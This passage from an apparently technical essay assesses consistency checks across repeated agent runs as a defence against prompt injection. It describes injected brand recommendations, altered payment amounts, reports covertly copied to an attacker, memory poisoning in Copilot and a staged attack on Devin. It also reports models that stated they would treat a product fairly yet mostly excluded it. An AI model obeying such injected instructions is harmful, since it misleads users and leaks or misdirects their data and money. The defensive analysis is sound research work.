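Rewording the task may still produce the disagreement that the consistency check relies on. A single wrong-answer injection in a document worked between 4% and 27% of the time, depending on the model, so it could easily fail under some wordings. But these are averages, and some injections may work nearly every time. Even when the runs disagree, the comparator has to detect differences as small as 10 a.m. changing to 11 a.m.

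### Comparing recommendations

Recommendations often have a definite structure that summaries lack. A comparator can check whether two answers have the same top choice, how many items their lists share, or how far an item has moved in the ranking.

A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of items in both lists divided by the number in either. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) uses it to measure how stable a chatbot's brand recommendations are when the same prompt is repeated. Two language models extract the brands, and a brand counts only if both classify it as recommended.

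To measure rank, *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) averages the reciprocal rank (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third) over repeated lists. A detector could look for a large change in this value between two runs.

In the invented example below, the first run recommends three hotels in the order Harbour, Park, Station. The last column gives the largest change in any hotel's reciprocal rank, counting a missing hotel's as zero.

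| Second run | Same top choice? | Jaccard similarity | Largest change in reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park, Harbour, Station | No | 1 | 0.50 |
| Harbour, Park, Grand | Yes | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Station, Harbour, Park | No | 1 | 0.67 |
| Grand, Harbour, Park | No | 0.50 | 1 |

Comparing only the top choice misses Grand when it enters in third place, and comparing overlap misses Station when it moves from last to first. Comparing ranks detects both changes, but it also flags the swap between Harbour and Park, which could happen without an injection because the two hotels are similar. None of these measures would detect a false description of Harbour or a booking link to the attacker's site, so the text around the list still has to be checked with one of the comparators for summaries.

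### When an injection makes the answers more alike

In *The Injection Paradox* (2026), Paeng tested models' recommendations for wireless earbuds. The models read 40 Korean documents about nine brands and picked two products. In the attacked version, one of the four documents about Edifier earbuds contained an instruction to recommend them, repeated in three places.

With clean documents, Claude Opus 4.6 put the Edifier product in its top two in 27 of 50 runs, or 54%. The user's request was the same in every run, and the sampling temperature was 1.0, a setting that leaves considerable randomness in the output. If runs are independent, the chance that two of them disagree about including this product is

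2 × 0.54 × 0.46 ≈ 50%.

Fifty runs give only a rough estimate of the clean rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 40–67%. But the chance of disagreement stays between 44% and 50% across that range. Two complete lists disagree at least as often, since they can also differ on the other brands.

Some of the disagreement may have come from the order of the documents, which changed from run to run. A defender using a saved copy could keep the order fixed. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), which covered 14,395 trials of product recommendations, position in the list explained 6.5% of the variation in rankings and product details explained 82.4%. If Opus behaves like the model in that study, fixing the order would probably help only a little.

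The injection had the opposite of its intended effect. The product's rate fell to 8% with Opus, and to zero in 50 runs when Paeng also lengthened the document and added persuasive claims. When Paeng instead replaced the document with a review of another brand, the rate was 28%, so the more elaborate attack harmed Edifier more than removing the document did. Paeng suggests, as a hypothesis, that the model may be penalising the whole brand, and that a rival could use this to suppress a competitor.

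The table gives the chance that two runs disagree about the product, calculated from Paeng's rates for the injected instruction alone.

| Model | Product in top two, clean → injected | Two runs disagree, clean → injected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% → 8% | 50% → 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% → 8% | 38% → 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% → 12% | 24% → 21% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% → 40% | 28% → 48% |

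With Opus, a comparator that checked whether this product appeared would raise more alarms on clean documents than on attacked ones. Across five runs, the answers would be mixed about 93% of the time on clean documents and 34% of the time after the injection. Raising the threshold can't correct this, because the attack reduces the disagreement that the detector looks for.

A successful injection can also make answers more alike. When the injected document was also longer, GPT-5-mini recommended the product in 98% of runs, up from 44%, and the chance that two runs disagreed fell from 49% to 4%. GPT-4o-mini's answers became less consistent, so a check could work better on that model.

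These results come from repeating one request, so they don't show what would happen if the task were reworded. The closest evidence is a test of different system prompts. When Paeng told Opus to judge the earbuds on specifications such as battery life and price, the product's rate under attack rose from 8% to 36%. Wording can therefore matter, although a system prompt isn't the user's task. If a defender compared one attacked run under each prompt, the two would differ on the product only 38% of the time, less often than two clean runs under the original prompt.

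The reasoning revealed the injection more reliably than the recommendations did. When Paeng required Opus and Sonnet to state whether each document contained an injection, both detected it in every trial. They still usually left the product out of their recommendations, even though they nearly always wrote that they would treat it fairly. The injected instruction was blunt, and Paeng doesn't report how often requiring this statement causes false alarms on clean documents.

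### Comparing tool calls and their arguments

A consistency check can compare tool calls, as MELON does, but it looks for calls that differ between variants of the task. Chang and colleagues warn that comparing tool names and the order of actions isn't enough, because an expected payment can still go to the wrong account.

One of Gong and colleagues' examples shows how small the difference between a correct action and an injected one can be. A user asks the agent to set up a recurring payment for the amount they usually pay for Spotify. The correct call schedules a payment of 50 for 1 April. One injection changes the amount to 51, and another changes the date to 2 April.

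Gong and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the tool and every key argument, such as the amount, date, recipient or object acted on, exactly matched the attacker's target. A defender could require the same match between two runs, which would flag both changes to the payment. The defender should probably apply this rule only to calls that change something, since two runs with no injection may use different search terms to find the same transaction.

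Gong and colleagues left free text out of this rule, so it wouldn't catch an email that goes to the right person but states the wrong total. Checking the message text requires one of the comparators used for summaries, which has the same weaknesses here.

A comparator also has to cover every action in a run. Chang and colleagues describe an injection in which an agent sends a report to the user's supervisor, as requested, but also sends a copy to the attacker. The final reply could be identical with and without the attack. If the injection failed in at least one run, comparing either all the tool calls or the final states would reveal the extra recipient.

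### Runs that change the world

Extra runs can repeat purchases and messages. They can also interfere with each other, so the check itself can make the answers conflict. If opening an email marks it as read, the first run may leave no unread emails for the second to summarise. If the first run books the last seat at the lowest fare, the price will be higher for the next run.

Running the variants can also multiply the harm of an attack. An injection that traps the agent in an endless loop would use up the time and compute allotted to every affected run. An injection that gets the agent to save a malicious rule in its long-term memory could influence all later runs, unless each has separate memory. Removing the page that contained the injection wouldn't undo the damage, because the agent may read its memory as trusted guidance.

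Shapira and colleagues suggest blocking repeated actions within a task, mainly to stop loops. A defender could extend this across runs, so that only one run can place a given order. But Shapira and colleagues note that a slightly changed action can get past such a rule, and that the rule can block legitimate retries. It also wouldn't help if the hijacked purchase came first.

It is safer to hold back actions such as payments until the comparison is done, so the system can find, before any money moves, that one read-only run would pay 50 and the other 51. To continue past a held-back action, a run needs a result for it. The system can invent a reply, such as "payment accepted", or run the action in a simulated copy of the service, but the agent's later steps are then only as realistic as that reply or simulation.

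Some attacks could go undetected in a simulated run. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which the assistant wrote the summary the user had requested, asked whether it was helpful, and saved the malicious instruction to memory only after the user replied. A simulated run that ended with the summary would look normal.

In another case, the first web page told the coding agent Devin to start a local web server and visit a second page, which contained the rest of the attack. A read-only run that stopped at the server command would never reach the second page. It would still reveal the odd command, which might be enough to raise an alarm if another variant of the task didn't produce it.

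Read-only runs aren't necessarily safe either. An agent can leak a password by putting it in a web address it visits. Displaying text can also have side effects. In an attack on a command-line assistant, the model only produced text, but the macOS Terminal program interpreted part of it as a command and sent private data over the network. The defender therefore needs to restrict outgoing requests and compare the outputs before displaying them.

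### What five runs cost

If one run costs R and comparing two outputs costs J, running n variants and comparing every pair costs

nR + J × n(n − 1)/2.

R is usually much larger than J for an agent that takes many steps, because the agent sends its growing context to the model at every step. Suppose a run makes ten model calls. The first has 5,000 tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), and each later call has 4,000 more than the one before. The run then uses 230,000 input tokens. Suppose it also writes 3,000 tokens, and the prices are $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. These figures are only illustrative, but they give:

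| | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 230,000 | 3,000 | $0.74 |
| Five runs | 1,150,000 | 15,000 | $3.68 |
| Ten comparisons of 1,500 tokens each | 15,000 | Very few | $0.05 |

The check costs about $3 extra per task, almost all of it for the extra runs. It is cheapest for simple reading tasks. Summarizing a single 6,000-token page five times, for example, would cost only 9 cents in input tokens.

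If each model call takes six seconds, a run of ten calls takes a minute, and five runs in sequence take five minutes. Running them in parallel avoids most of this delay, but the system has to wait for the slowest run. If each run independently has a 20% chance of taking two minutes instead of one, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five will.

### Use in deployed products

Published accounts of deployed products describe other defences. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI's measures for Operator included asking the user to confirm sensitive actions, scanning for prompt injections, and training the model to resist them. Google's critic for Chrome checks proposed actions individually. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) report in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that Anthropic runs probes on tool outputs in many of its products. A probe is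 a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as the model processes text. These accounts may not cover every defence, so they don't rule out a consistency check.

Kale and Vishwanath describe a common arrangement in which a fast filter screens everything the agent reads and sends suspicious items to a slower check, such as another language model that takes about a second per item. A consistency check would add less computation if it were used as the slower check. If the filter flags 1% of clean tool outputs and a task involves ten of them, it would flag about 10% of clean tasks. Running four extra variants only on those tasks would raise the average number of runs per clean task from one to about 1.4.

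The check would then depend on what the filter catches. With a threshold meant to flag about 1% of normal outputs, Kale and Vishwanath's improved probe caught a median of 95% of successful attacks in applications it had trained on and 82% in new ones. They didn't test attackers who try to deceive the probe. Their attacks contained requests for something other than the user's task, so a false fare or invoice total with no separate request might never reach the second check.
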